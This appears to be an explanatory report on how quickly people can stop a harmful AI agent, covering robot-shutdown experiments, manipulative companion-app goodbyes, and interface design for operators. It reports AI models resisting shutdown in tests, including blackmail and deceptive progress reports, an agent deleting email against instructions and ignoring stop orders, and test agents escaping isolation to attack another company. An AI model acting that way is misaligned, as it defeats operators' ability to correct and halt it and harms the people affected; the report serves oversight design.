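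People with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant the request, as were people who said it had made them tense or uncomfortable. The second result is a concern for emergencies, which are already tense, although here the request itself caused the tension. Some people in the study supervised the robot, and others worked with it as an equal. The supervisors were quicker to reject the request and slower to accept it, which is mildly reassuring because an operator is also in charge of the agent.

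People's reluctance may also give way when another person insists, though an engineer working alone at night would have nobody there to do so. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an experimenter urged participants to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks, and all of them gave the maximum shock. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, most participants hesitated for less than 25 seconds before standing up to hit the robot, and only three refused.

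People can feel uncomfortable about switching off a robot even if it doesn't speak or look human. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching. A researcher then asked them to turn it off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, the motors all cut out at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described this in negative terms, such as "dying". For the other half, the arm slowly folded itself up first, and only three of 20 described it negatively.

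Oberlender and Erel did not measure hesitation, and the students reacted after they had pressed the switch. The collapse might make people more reluctant next time, but the study did not test that. Oberlender and Erel recommend designing gentler shutdowns, which makes sense for a robot in a home or a workshop. But if an agent is damaging a live system, any extra time a gentler shutdown takes would let the damage continue.

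### What the hesitation could cost

In Horstmann's experiment, the objection added about five seconds to the average wait, which is less than 1% of the engineer's ten minutes. The largest gap in Bartneck's experiment, 23 seconds, is about 4%. Such delays would matter only if the agent were doing damage very quickly. For instance, an agent deleting 100 records a second would delete 500 records in five seconds.

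The people who left the robot on are more worrying, because an agent that stays on can keep doing damage. But leaving the robot on did no harm in these experiments, and many participants thought it was the kind thing to do. An engineer watching orders fail has a strong reason to act, which may outweigh any sympathy for the software. The engineer would also usually be closing a program rather than switching off a machine with a voice and a body. But stress could make it harder for the engineer to judge the software's objection. We can't tell from the experiments which of these effects would be larger.

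People can also fail to stop a machine that makes no objection. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, which caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Passers-by may have assumed that stopping the escalator was somebody else's job, whereas an AI system's operator knows that stopping the system is theirs. Still, the case suggests that some of the delay in stopping an AI might have nothing to do with what it writes, so an experiment on AI objections would need a comparison group whose system stays silent.

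### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps provide the clearest evidence that a product can hold people's attention as they try to leave. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, an AI model played the part of the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, an average of 37% of farewells got manipulative replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

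De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then had to send a goodbye message, and the companion answered with one of six randomly chosen replies. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Messages the person then sent | Time the person then stayed |
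|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Surprise that the person was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea that it needed the person | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint led to about 16 times as many messages, and the paper's figure of "up to 14×" probably counts only the increase. The multiple is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. The extra time is easier to interpret, since the hint kept people an average of 82 seconds longer, which would be about 14% of the engineer's ten minutes.

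The hint worked mainly by making people curious about information the companion had withheld. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the conversations that continued, and everyone in the sample who had received the hint showed curiosity, often by asking for the information.

The more forceful replies made some people angry, and they wrote back to complain or correct the companion. This increased the number of messages and words, but anger did not explain why people stayed longer, probably because these exchanges were short.

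Politeness also kept people talking. About 43% of the sample replied politely, and one person offered to come back after 8 p.m., even though the companion had just pretended to grab them. Three-quarters of the sample repeated that they were leaving, so many were still trying to get away while they typed.

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra messages or time. The evidence that curiosity, anger and politeness did is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked. De Freitas and colleagues assigned the replies at random, but they measured curiosity and anger by asking people afterwards how they had felt, and identified politeness by reading the conversations.

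In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Its effect therefore does not seem to depend on a long relationship, and an engineer who has used an assistant for only a few minutes could also be susceptible.

In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined receiving it. They rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The plea and the pretend grab made people more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not. A developer who looked only at complaints and cancellations could therefore miss the reply that keeps people on the app longest.

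Participants in the first two experiments had no urgent reason to leave, and they said goodbye because they were instructed to. An engineer in an outage would probably care less about being polite to software. Curiosity seems more likely to affect the engineer too, because the assistant might have information the engineer needs. If it writes "before you stop me, there is something you should know about the database", ignoring it could be a mistake.

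### Do AI models resist being shut down?

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the two best-known examples. In a fictional office scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. In a study of 13 models by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, when it would have interrupted their task.

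Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. The study by Schlatter and colleagues used a single task with no serious harm at stake. The models had instructions to finish the task and no reason to think the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3. It remained at 72% in xAI's Grok 4, but fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by making the instructions clearer.

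This is a reasonable reading, but resistance can cause an operator trouble without causing a catastrophe. A model that resists only unclear instructions is still a problem for an engineer typing in a hurry. Perez also points out that, in the same study, most models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown came in the developer's standing instructions rather than in the user's message. Exact wording and placement evidently matter, and an operator may not have time to get them right. The models in the study date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to models from late 2026.

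Perez cites a much lower figure, roughly 16%, for resistance to shutdown in realistic situations. It comes from *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), which placed 21 models in simulated workplaces where the agent had both a safe way to solve a problem and a harmful one. In scenarios where the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions, it took the harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, 15.8% of the time. The figure measures how often models acted harmfully in those scenarios, not how often they refused to shut down or argued against it.

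It also doesn't measure how often such behaviour happens in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues designed every scenario to contain a temptation. It is more useful for comparison. Agents took the harmful action more often (26.0% of the time) when it offered a shortcut through their work. Across all the scenarios, they used blackmail in 0.3% of the cases designed to tempt them into it, but deceived people in 37.0% of the cases designed to tempt them into deception. Deception is the more practical concern for an operator, since an agent that falsely reports good progress can postpone its shutdown without objecting to it.

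These tests recorded what models did in simulations. None tested whether a model's argument delayed a real operator's decision. The robot and companion experiments measured people's reactions, but with scripted messages. Together, the studies make it plausible that an AI agent could talk an operator out of stopping it, though no experiment has yet combined the two approaches.

### Telling a useful objection from a delaying one

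If an agent says "I am halfway through moving 3,000 orders, and stopping now will corrupt them", an engineer will find that harder to dismiss than a claim that it is afraid of the dark, because it might be true. Perez notes that an abrupt stop in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Unquestioning obedience can also do harm. In one case Perez describes, an agent should have objected but instead shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

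Companies therefore shouldn't train agents never to object. The engineer has to decide whether an objection is worth the time it takes to check, and a simple rule can help:

*Check first if: chance the objection is right × harm from stopping now > minutes needed to check × damage per minute*

Suppose the agent is corrupting 200 orders a minute, and its objection is that stopping it would corrupt 3,000 (the numbers are invented). Checking the objection takes two minutes, during which the agent corrupts another 400 orders. Checking is worthwhile if the objection has more than a 13% chance of being right (400 divided by 3,000). If the agent were corrupting 1,000 orders a minute, the chance would have to be above 67%. The rule assumes that the check gives a reliable answer and that the engineer can avoid the harm if the objection is right.

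The chance that an objection is right depends on how often the agent objects when stopping would be safe. Suppose that stopping is dangerous one time in ten, and that two agents send the same message when they object. The first objects in 90% of the dangerous cases and 80% of the safe ones. When it objects, there is only an 11% chance that stopping is dangerous, so at 200 orders a minute the engineer should stop it immediately. The second also objects in 90% of the dangerous cases, but in only 5% of the safe ones. Its objections are right 67% of the time, so the engineer should check before stopping it.

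A team could estimate these rates before an emergency by running the agent on a copy of the system, ordering it to stop at random moments, and recording whether it objects and whether stopping causes damage. Without this record, the engineer has to guess the odds during the outage.

The engineer can also judge an objection by its content. In a useful one, the agent states the harm at once, unlike the companion app's hint, which people had to ask about. The agent also says how long it needs and points to something the engineer can check without relying on it, such as the database's own log. The engineer may be stopping the agent because it seems to be malfunctioning, which makes its own account less trustworthy. If the agent asks for two minutes and then for two more, its first estimate was wrong, and the engineer should trust the second one less.

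Even a true objection can mislead if it leaves out the harm of letting the agent continue. The agent may be right that stopping would corrupt 3,000 orders, but not mention that it is corrupting 200 every minute. The engineer should get the second figure from the monitoring screen. None of the experiments above tested whether people can compare such harms under pressure, and someone with only a few minutes to decide may not manage the arithmetic.

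A team can decide in advance, for each task, what the engineer should do when there is no time to check. If the agent is only reading logs, stopping it can't corrupt anything, so the engineer can ignore any claim that it would. If it is moving customer records, the team might allow it 30 seconds to finish the current batch, after which the engineer stops it regardless of its output.

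## Why can it take so long to stop an AI agent that is doing damage?

Stopping an AI agent can take time even after its operator has decided to do it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, typed three orders telling an agent to stop deleting her email. None of them worked, so she had to run to the computer hosting the agent to stop it.

### Three orders that did not work

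Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It had worked well on a small test inbox. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and a description of her screenshots. At 6:00 in the evening, she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The timestamps show only the minute, so the four messages span between two and four minutes. The agent kept running commands during this time. A note in one of them described a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except emails on a list to keep. Another was an instruction to keep looping until everything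 old was gone. Yue then ran to her Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and ended the agent's processes there. The record does not show when she did this.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses the earlier parts of a long session and some details are lost, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. The compressed version apparently kept the task of clearing out old email but lost the instruction to ask first. That would explain why the agent started deleting email, but not why it continued after three new orders to stop.

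Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Çıtak (2026) reports more than 200 emails, and an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as "hundreds". According to Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), the researcher Kate Crawford told an industry conference that it was the "entire inbox". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue may have recovered the emails, because the commands in the screenshots moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps messages for 30 days.

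A single case shows that this kind of failure can happen. We can't estimate how often it does from the cases that make the news, because people rarely post about an agent that stopped when they told it to.

### Asking an agent to stop and halting it

A typed request to stop works only if the model receives it, processes it, and acts on it, whereas a stop control bypasses the model. Perez explains that a model only produces text, so its request to delete an email has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out. An operator can therefore halt the agent by ending that program, cutting its network connection, or withdrawing its *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other services.

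A stop control can also be a typed word, if the program reacts to it directly. OpenClaw already had such a control, which ended the run if a whole message matched an entry on a short list. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list then contained "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and that the command "/stop" also worked. Longer phrases did not match. Soon afterwards, version 2026.2.24 added many more phrases, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026).

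| Time | Yue's message | Would have halted the agent before the update | Would halt it after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | A question about what it was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

If Yue was running the older code, she could probably have halted the agent from her phone by sending just "stop". Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her this afterwards. The release notes do not mention her case, but all three of her orders are now on the list.

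The update only partly fixes the problem. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* does not list "Stop deleting my email", so the program would pass it to the model as an ordinary message. The program can't simply search for the word "stop", because "don't stop until you've finished" also contains it. "Wait", which worked in February, is no longer on the published list.

By default, ordinary messages sent during a run now reach the model at its next step. If the current step is a command that loops through thousands of emails, an order to stop may not reach the model until the loop ends. Users can choose a setting that ends the run whenever a new message arrives. But the documented way to end some background processes is to ask the agent to do it, which again depends on the agent's cooperation.

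### Where the seconds go

Before operators can stop an agent, they have to notice the damage and realize the agent is causing it. Yue could see the commands in her chat window, but we don't know how long the agent had been deleting emails before 6:00. Her first message was a question, which was reasonable, but it took time to ask and she would have had to read any reply.

People may misunderstand an alarm. Perez describes a gas leak at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, where control room staff received several alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. Four workers died. Even people who understand the danger may not act. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them.

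The operator then has to choose a way to stop the agent. Yue spent at least a minute trying different wordings. Knowing about a control in advance may save much of this time. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders of the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, compared with more than 20 minutes the first time. The two accidents may have differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the campaign helped.

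Finally, the operator has to reach the control and check that it worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a train carriage. They saw little or no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. An operator who gets no confirmation may likewise try something riskier. OpenClaw's "/stop" command helps because its reply includes the number of helper agents it stopped.

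The following table compares three ways for the engineer with the failing payment service to stop a repair agent. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Typed request | Stop control on the screen | Stop control in another room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Understanding | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Choosing a channel | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
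| Reaching and using it | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Waiting for it to take effect | 20 seconds, if the agent obeys | 1 second | 1 second |
| Confirming | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Total | 80 seconds | 66 seconds | 116 seconds |

If the request fails, the engineer has to use the stop control as well, and the agent continues to do damage in the meantime. To keep the average delay short, the engineer can follow a simple rule:

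*Ask first only if: chance the agent obeys > seconds to ask and check ÷ seconds to use the stop control and check*

Asking the agent to stop and checking that it has takes 35 seconds here. Using the on-screen control takes 21 seconds, so asking first never saves time. Using the control in the other room takes 71 seconds, so asking first saves time on average if the agent has more than a 49% chance of obeying. After one failed request, the engineer should usually lower their estimate of that chance and go to the other room. With a phone, the engineer can send a request and start running immediately, which adds only the few seconds of typing.

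Moving the stop control closer to the operator saves more time than improving the wording. For example, an engineer could set up a way to revoke the agent's credentials using a phone. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a technology editor, James Wilson, who recommends running agents in a *virtual machine* (a simulated computer inside a real one) on an isolated network with strict limits on what can go in and out. Wilson recommends this for security, but it would also let an operator shut down the agent's whole environment without affecting anything else.

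### Who may halt what

Yue owned the computer, the inbox and the agent. In a company, different people may control each of these. A more serious case from July 2026 involved two companies. As Perez recounts, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the internet. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it had no obvious way to halt the agents themselves because it did not know whose they were. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

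Perez argues that stopping a machine is a legal and organisational problem as well as a technical one. A workable arrangement must specify what people can halt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. This is simple for an escalator, because anyone can see the danger and press the stop button. With an AI agent, the developer, the company using it and the cloud provider may each be able to stop only part of the system. The person who sees the danger may have neither the authority nor the means to stop the agent, and the company that profits from it may have little reason to.

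Yue had the authority to halt the agent but didn't know how to do it from her phone. An engineer could have the password to shut an agent down but work under a company rule that reserves the decision for a manager. Finding the manager could take longer than every other step combined. California dealt with a similar problem after a refinery fire in 2012. Its rules now let any refinery employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could authorize its on-call engineer in advance to shut down agents.

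Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been feasible but was missing, the missing stop was mostly technical for agents and physical harm, and mostly legal for harms such as deepfakes and fraud. This last finding is less certain because the two models initially agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and many of them did not involve an operator working against a deadline.

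Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, along with emergency powers for public authorities and plans for when a stop fails. Only the working stops and the plans would help much in a ten-minute outage, since no authority is likely to act that quickly.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices, to make sure that the people overseeing a system can stop it. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to monitor the system, override its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

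These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

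Article 14 does not specify how quickly a system must halt or whether the stop button must be within the operator's reach. Perez also objects that it leaves open who may order a halt, on what evidence, and what follows if the halt is late or unjustified. A law that covers many kinds of product could reasonably leave such details to technical standards, but delays in preparing those standards were one reason for the 2026 changes.

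OpenClaw's stop word was arguably a "similar procedure", yet Yue apparently didn't think to send it by itself. A court might decide that an obscure control does not really enable anyone to interrupt the system. The question probably wouldn't arise for her agent or the online shop's, since managing email and repairing servers aren't obvious high-risk uses.

### The cost of a needless stop

Stopping the agent can itself cause harm, so the engineer can't always halt it at the first sign of trouble. The agent might be halfway through moving orders, or the failing service might be running on a temporary workaround that only the agent is maintaining.

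Stopping a machine can be dangerous if people don't know what depends on it, as a 2013 railway disaster in Quebec shows. Perez describes an oil train parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, held by air brakes and too few hand brakes. When its locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, so they slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Because abrupt stops can be dangerous, machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop first. An agent could likewise have one control that lets it finish its current operation before stopping and another that ends everything immediately.

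A stop can also affect more than it needs to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Similarly, an engineer who revokes a password that the agent shares with other programs could shut down other programs that were working properly.

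False alarms waste time even when stopping is safe. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An engineer's false alarms would be honest mistakes, but they would still interrupt useful work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does damage in five of every 1,000 runs. An engineer who stops it at the first suspicious sign catches all five, saving 300 minutes each time, or 1,500 in total, but also stops 50 harmless runs. If each needless stop wastes ten minutes, the engineer loses only 500 minutes. But if each one leaves half-finished work that takes 40 minutes to repair, the engineer loses 2,000 minutes, more than the early stops save. Engineers lose less time to needless stops when the agent can pause cleanly and resume where it left off.

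## Which interface safeguards protect attention when time is short?

Stopping an agent is a last resort, and designers can reduce the attention it takes while it keeps working by changing when it sends messages, how much it writes and which actions need approval. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards with people, but rarely with a language model and almost never under a real deadline.

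### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gives the example of someone steering a drone while eight software agents search for information that could affect its mission. With *immediate* interruption, an agent that finds something makes the person stop steering and deal with it. With *negotiated* interruption, the agent announces that it has something, and the person decides whether and when to look at it. With *mediated* interruption, another program judges when the person is free enough to be interrupted. With *scheduled* interruption, messages arrive only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

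To compare these methods, McFarlane had 36 people play a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Saving a diplomat took three well-timed bounces over about 14 seconds. A second task, matching coloured shapes, came up 80 times in each four-and-a-half-minute round. While on screen, it covered the game, which kept running. In the negotiated version, a blank shape flashed for 0.15 seconds and players switched tasks when they chose. The mediated version held the shapes back until few diplomats were in the air, and the scheduled version presented them every 25 seconds.

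| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Saving diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Starting the matching task promptly | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Completing the matching tasks | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Avoiding wrong key presses | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Pleasing the players | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate interruption is better when even a small delay in handling the interruption matters. An assistant could follow this by showing a small mark when it finds something, which the engineer can open after finishing a step. A warning that the order queue is about to overflow should appear immediately.

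The scheduled version probably did badly because about seven shapes had piled up by each switch, and players had to clear them all before returning to the game. An assistant that holds its findings for a long summary every few minutes could cause the same problem. The test did not show that the mediated version saved more diplomats than the immediate one. The mediated version judged how busy players were only by counting the diplomats on the screen, and an assistant that judges how busy an engineer is by typing speed might do no better.

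Like an outage, the game did not pause for the player. But the shapes had nothing to do with the diplomats, whereas an AI's message usually concerns the outage, so an engineer who leaves it unopened may miss the answer.

Two studies of AI coding assistants that offer help unasked also suggest waiting for a natural break. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53% of 398 such offers, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Offers worked best between pieces of work. For example, programmers engaged with 73% of those that followed a multi-line code change. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 offers over five days of ordinary work. Developers engaged with 52% of those that came as they saved a finished set of changes, but only 31% of those that came just after they rejected an AI edit.

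Neither study had a deadline, and engaging with an offer doesn't mean that it helped. Offers made at different moments also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is reasonable to design an assistant not to send another message after a user rejects a suggestion.

### When a message is worth the interruption

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper first presented in 1999, give a rule for deciding whether to send an alert:

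*Net value of an alert = expected loss avoided by knowing sooner − expected cost of the interruption*

The computer should send the alert when waiting is likely to do more harm than interrupting the user.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant detects the second service failing while the engineer is studying the first. The second failure loses 40 orders a minute, which the engineer could prevent as soon as they knew about it. Without an alert, the engineer will next look up in about three minutes, so waiting would lose 120 orders. The first failure loses 100 orders a minute, and the interruption would delay its repair by 30 seconds, losing 50 orders. The alert would save a net 70 orders, so the assistant should send it. If the assistant estimated only a 30% chance that the second service was failing, the expected loss from waiting would be 36 orders, less than the 50 lost by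 interrupting, and it should not send the alert. The two losses are equal when the estimated chance is about 42%.

Combining messages can make an interruption worthwhile. Three minor findings might each save 20 orders, too few to justify an interruption that loses 50. If one alert with all three loses 55, because it takes slightly longer to read, it still saves 60 and is worth sending. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the values can overstate the benefit when the messages concern the same thing, as alarms during an outage often do.

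If a message arrives while the person is busy, the computer can also hold it until the person is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, examines this method, called *bounded deferral*.

For office work, short delays to alerts seem to be enough. The researchers analysed three days of computer records from 113 colleagues who had set rules for when they counted as busy. The 4,803 busy periods lasted 43 seconds on average, and most ended within a minute or two. For two other participants, the researchers calculated the effect of delaying a week of email alerts by up to four minutes when the person was busy. The number arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to zero for the other. These figures are based on logs, so they indicate how many interruptions the method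 could avoid, but not whether people would have worked better.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, work out how long to hold a message. If a busy person is equally likely to become free at any moment, their result comes to:

*Hold the message while: loss per minute of delay < cost of interrupting ÷ average minutes until the person is free*

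If interrupting an office worker loses 50 orders, and the worker becomes free after 43 seconds on average, an assistant should interrupt only when delaying a message would lose more than 70 orders a minute. The alert about the second service should therefore wait, because delaying it loses 40 orders a minute. The engineer in the outage pauses only every three minutes, which lowers the threshold to about 17 orders a minute, so the same alert should interrupt immediately. People pause less often in emergencies, so an assistant that uses office settings during an outage will hold urgent messages for too long.

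A time limit on holding a message is most useful when a delay is harmless at first but later causes losses. Suppose a backup process has failed, and the system will lose no orders for four minutes and 100 a minute after that. The assistant should hold the message for up to four minutes. The engineer has about a 74% chance of pausing before then and seeing it without being interrupted.

Bounded deferral needs estimates that a general chat assistant doesn't have, such as the loss from each minute of delay and the chance of a pause. A team can approximate it by deciding in advance which alarms interrupt, which wait up to a minute for a pause, and which the engineer sees only on request. Nobody has tested this simpler version in an outage.

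### Silence and limits on questions

Aviation and process control have strict standards for limiting interruptions. Since 1981, the US "sterile cockpit" rule has barred airline crews from non-essential conversation and tasks during taxiing, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. Many airliners also hold back less urgent alerts during part of the take-off, because a distracted crew might abandon it at a dangerous speed. In industrial control rooms, engineers commonly treat more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood that one operator can't handle properly. An AI agent that asks for four approvals a minute would make 40 requests in that time.

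These rules came mainly from accidents and engineering judgement, so they can suggest ideas for AI assistants but aren't evidence about them. They also work best against clearly irrelevant messages. McFarlane describes how air traffic control interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist with new taxi instructions and a wind warning. Both messages concerned the flight. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps set wrongly, and crashed. A silence rule would have allowed those messages, so operators also need something that shows which step they left unfinished.

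Complete silence can also be distracting. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off their email alerts for a week. Some then checked their email less often, but others checked it more. People said they valued knowing what had arrived, though only about a quarter of alerts had made them switch to their email at once. An engineer with a silent assistant might likewise keep opening its window to check for findings. A short status line, such as "still reading logs, nothing found", might prevent this, though that is only a suggestion.

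Designers can also limit how many questions an agent asks. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits of one to three questions per task on eight language models doing customer-service work such as handling returns and flight bookings. The limits cut the estimated demand on the customer's attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the demand by only about 16% on average, compared with 54% for the limits, but it also lowered the score less.

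Another language model played the customers, so the test didn't use any real customer's attention. It estimated the demand on attention with a score that counted each question and added more if the question was hard to read or unnecessary. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the score 75% of the time about which conversation took more effort. The score is therefore informative about effort, but it doesn't measure time.

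Many of the agents' unnecessary questions were about things the customer had already said or the agents could look up. When the agents checked each question against a record of earlier answers, the demand on customers' attention fell by another 13% and scores dropped only a little. This check seems especially useful in an outage, where an agent should never ask the engineer for a number that is in the logs.

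An agent that had used up its questions carried on without asking, which could be disastrous if the next question was whether to delete a database. Zhang and colleagues exempted the confirmations that a company's rules required from the limit, and a tool for handling outages would need the same exemption. An agent that has no questions left and is unsure about a risky step should not take it.

### What the message contains

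Shortening a reply from 300 words to 50 saves about a minute of reading. The simplest way is to give the recommended action first, then one thing the engineer can check, and the reasons only on request. NASA's drone assistant worked roughly like this, but its test did not measure the effect of the format separately.

It is less clear whether the message should recommend an action or only point out a problem. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested both approaches on about 300 chess players, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, an AI revealed the best move in some games, only warned that the moment was important in others, and gave no help in the rest. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Revealing the best move helped most at the critical moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Players who got only a warning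 improved less at first but also played better afterwards.

The warning gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being told the move, while weaker players gained less from it. Poulidis and colleagues suggest recommending an action when speed matters more than reflection, provided the advice is reliable. The chess advice was nearly always right, but no assistant is guaranteed to be that reliable during an unfamiliar outage.

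Whether the AI should recommend an action or point to something to check may depend on how many decisions remain. If one restart will end the outage, a recommendation saves time and there are no later steps to get wrong. If the restart is the first of five steps, an experienced engineer may do better with a message such as "look at the network change at 14:10". People also differ in whether they use recommendations. In the trauma experiment, 18 of the 35 clinicians said they had considered the AI's recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them.

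Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's is a common safeguard against overreliance. In the medicine puzzles, it reduced overreliance under time pressure but slowed people down. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which such methods made people accept less of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, and users found the systems less useful.

An engineer can avoid most of the delay by forming a guess while the AI is still searching. The assistant could then ask for that guess in a few words before it shows its diagnosis, and skip the question if the engineer has already acted. This would at least record what the engineer thought before seeing the advice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest asking questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before high-stakes approvals. Such a question could be worth 20 seconds before an engineer erases a database,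 but not before a restart that takes five seconds to reverse.

Short messages also carry a risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training could favour confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve quickly. A 50-word reply would be well suited to getting that kind of approval. Naming something the engineer can check, such as a graph, keeps the message short without requiring the engineer to take it on trust.

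### Fewer approvals, on larger questions

Reviewing a whole plan can replace many separate approvals. If the engineer spends 40 seconds on a plan instead of six seconds on each of 20 prompts, the review takes 80 seconds less. The engineer can also see how the steps fit together, which is hard to judge when approving one command at a time.

A plan is useful only if the agent keeps to it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. A separate program should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent if the two differ. Another option is *batch review*, in which the person examines all the changes together after the agent finishes a unit of work. Because the review comes after the action, this suits edits to a draft but not the deletion of data.

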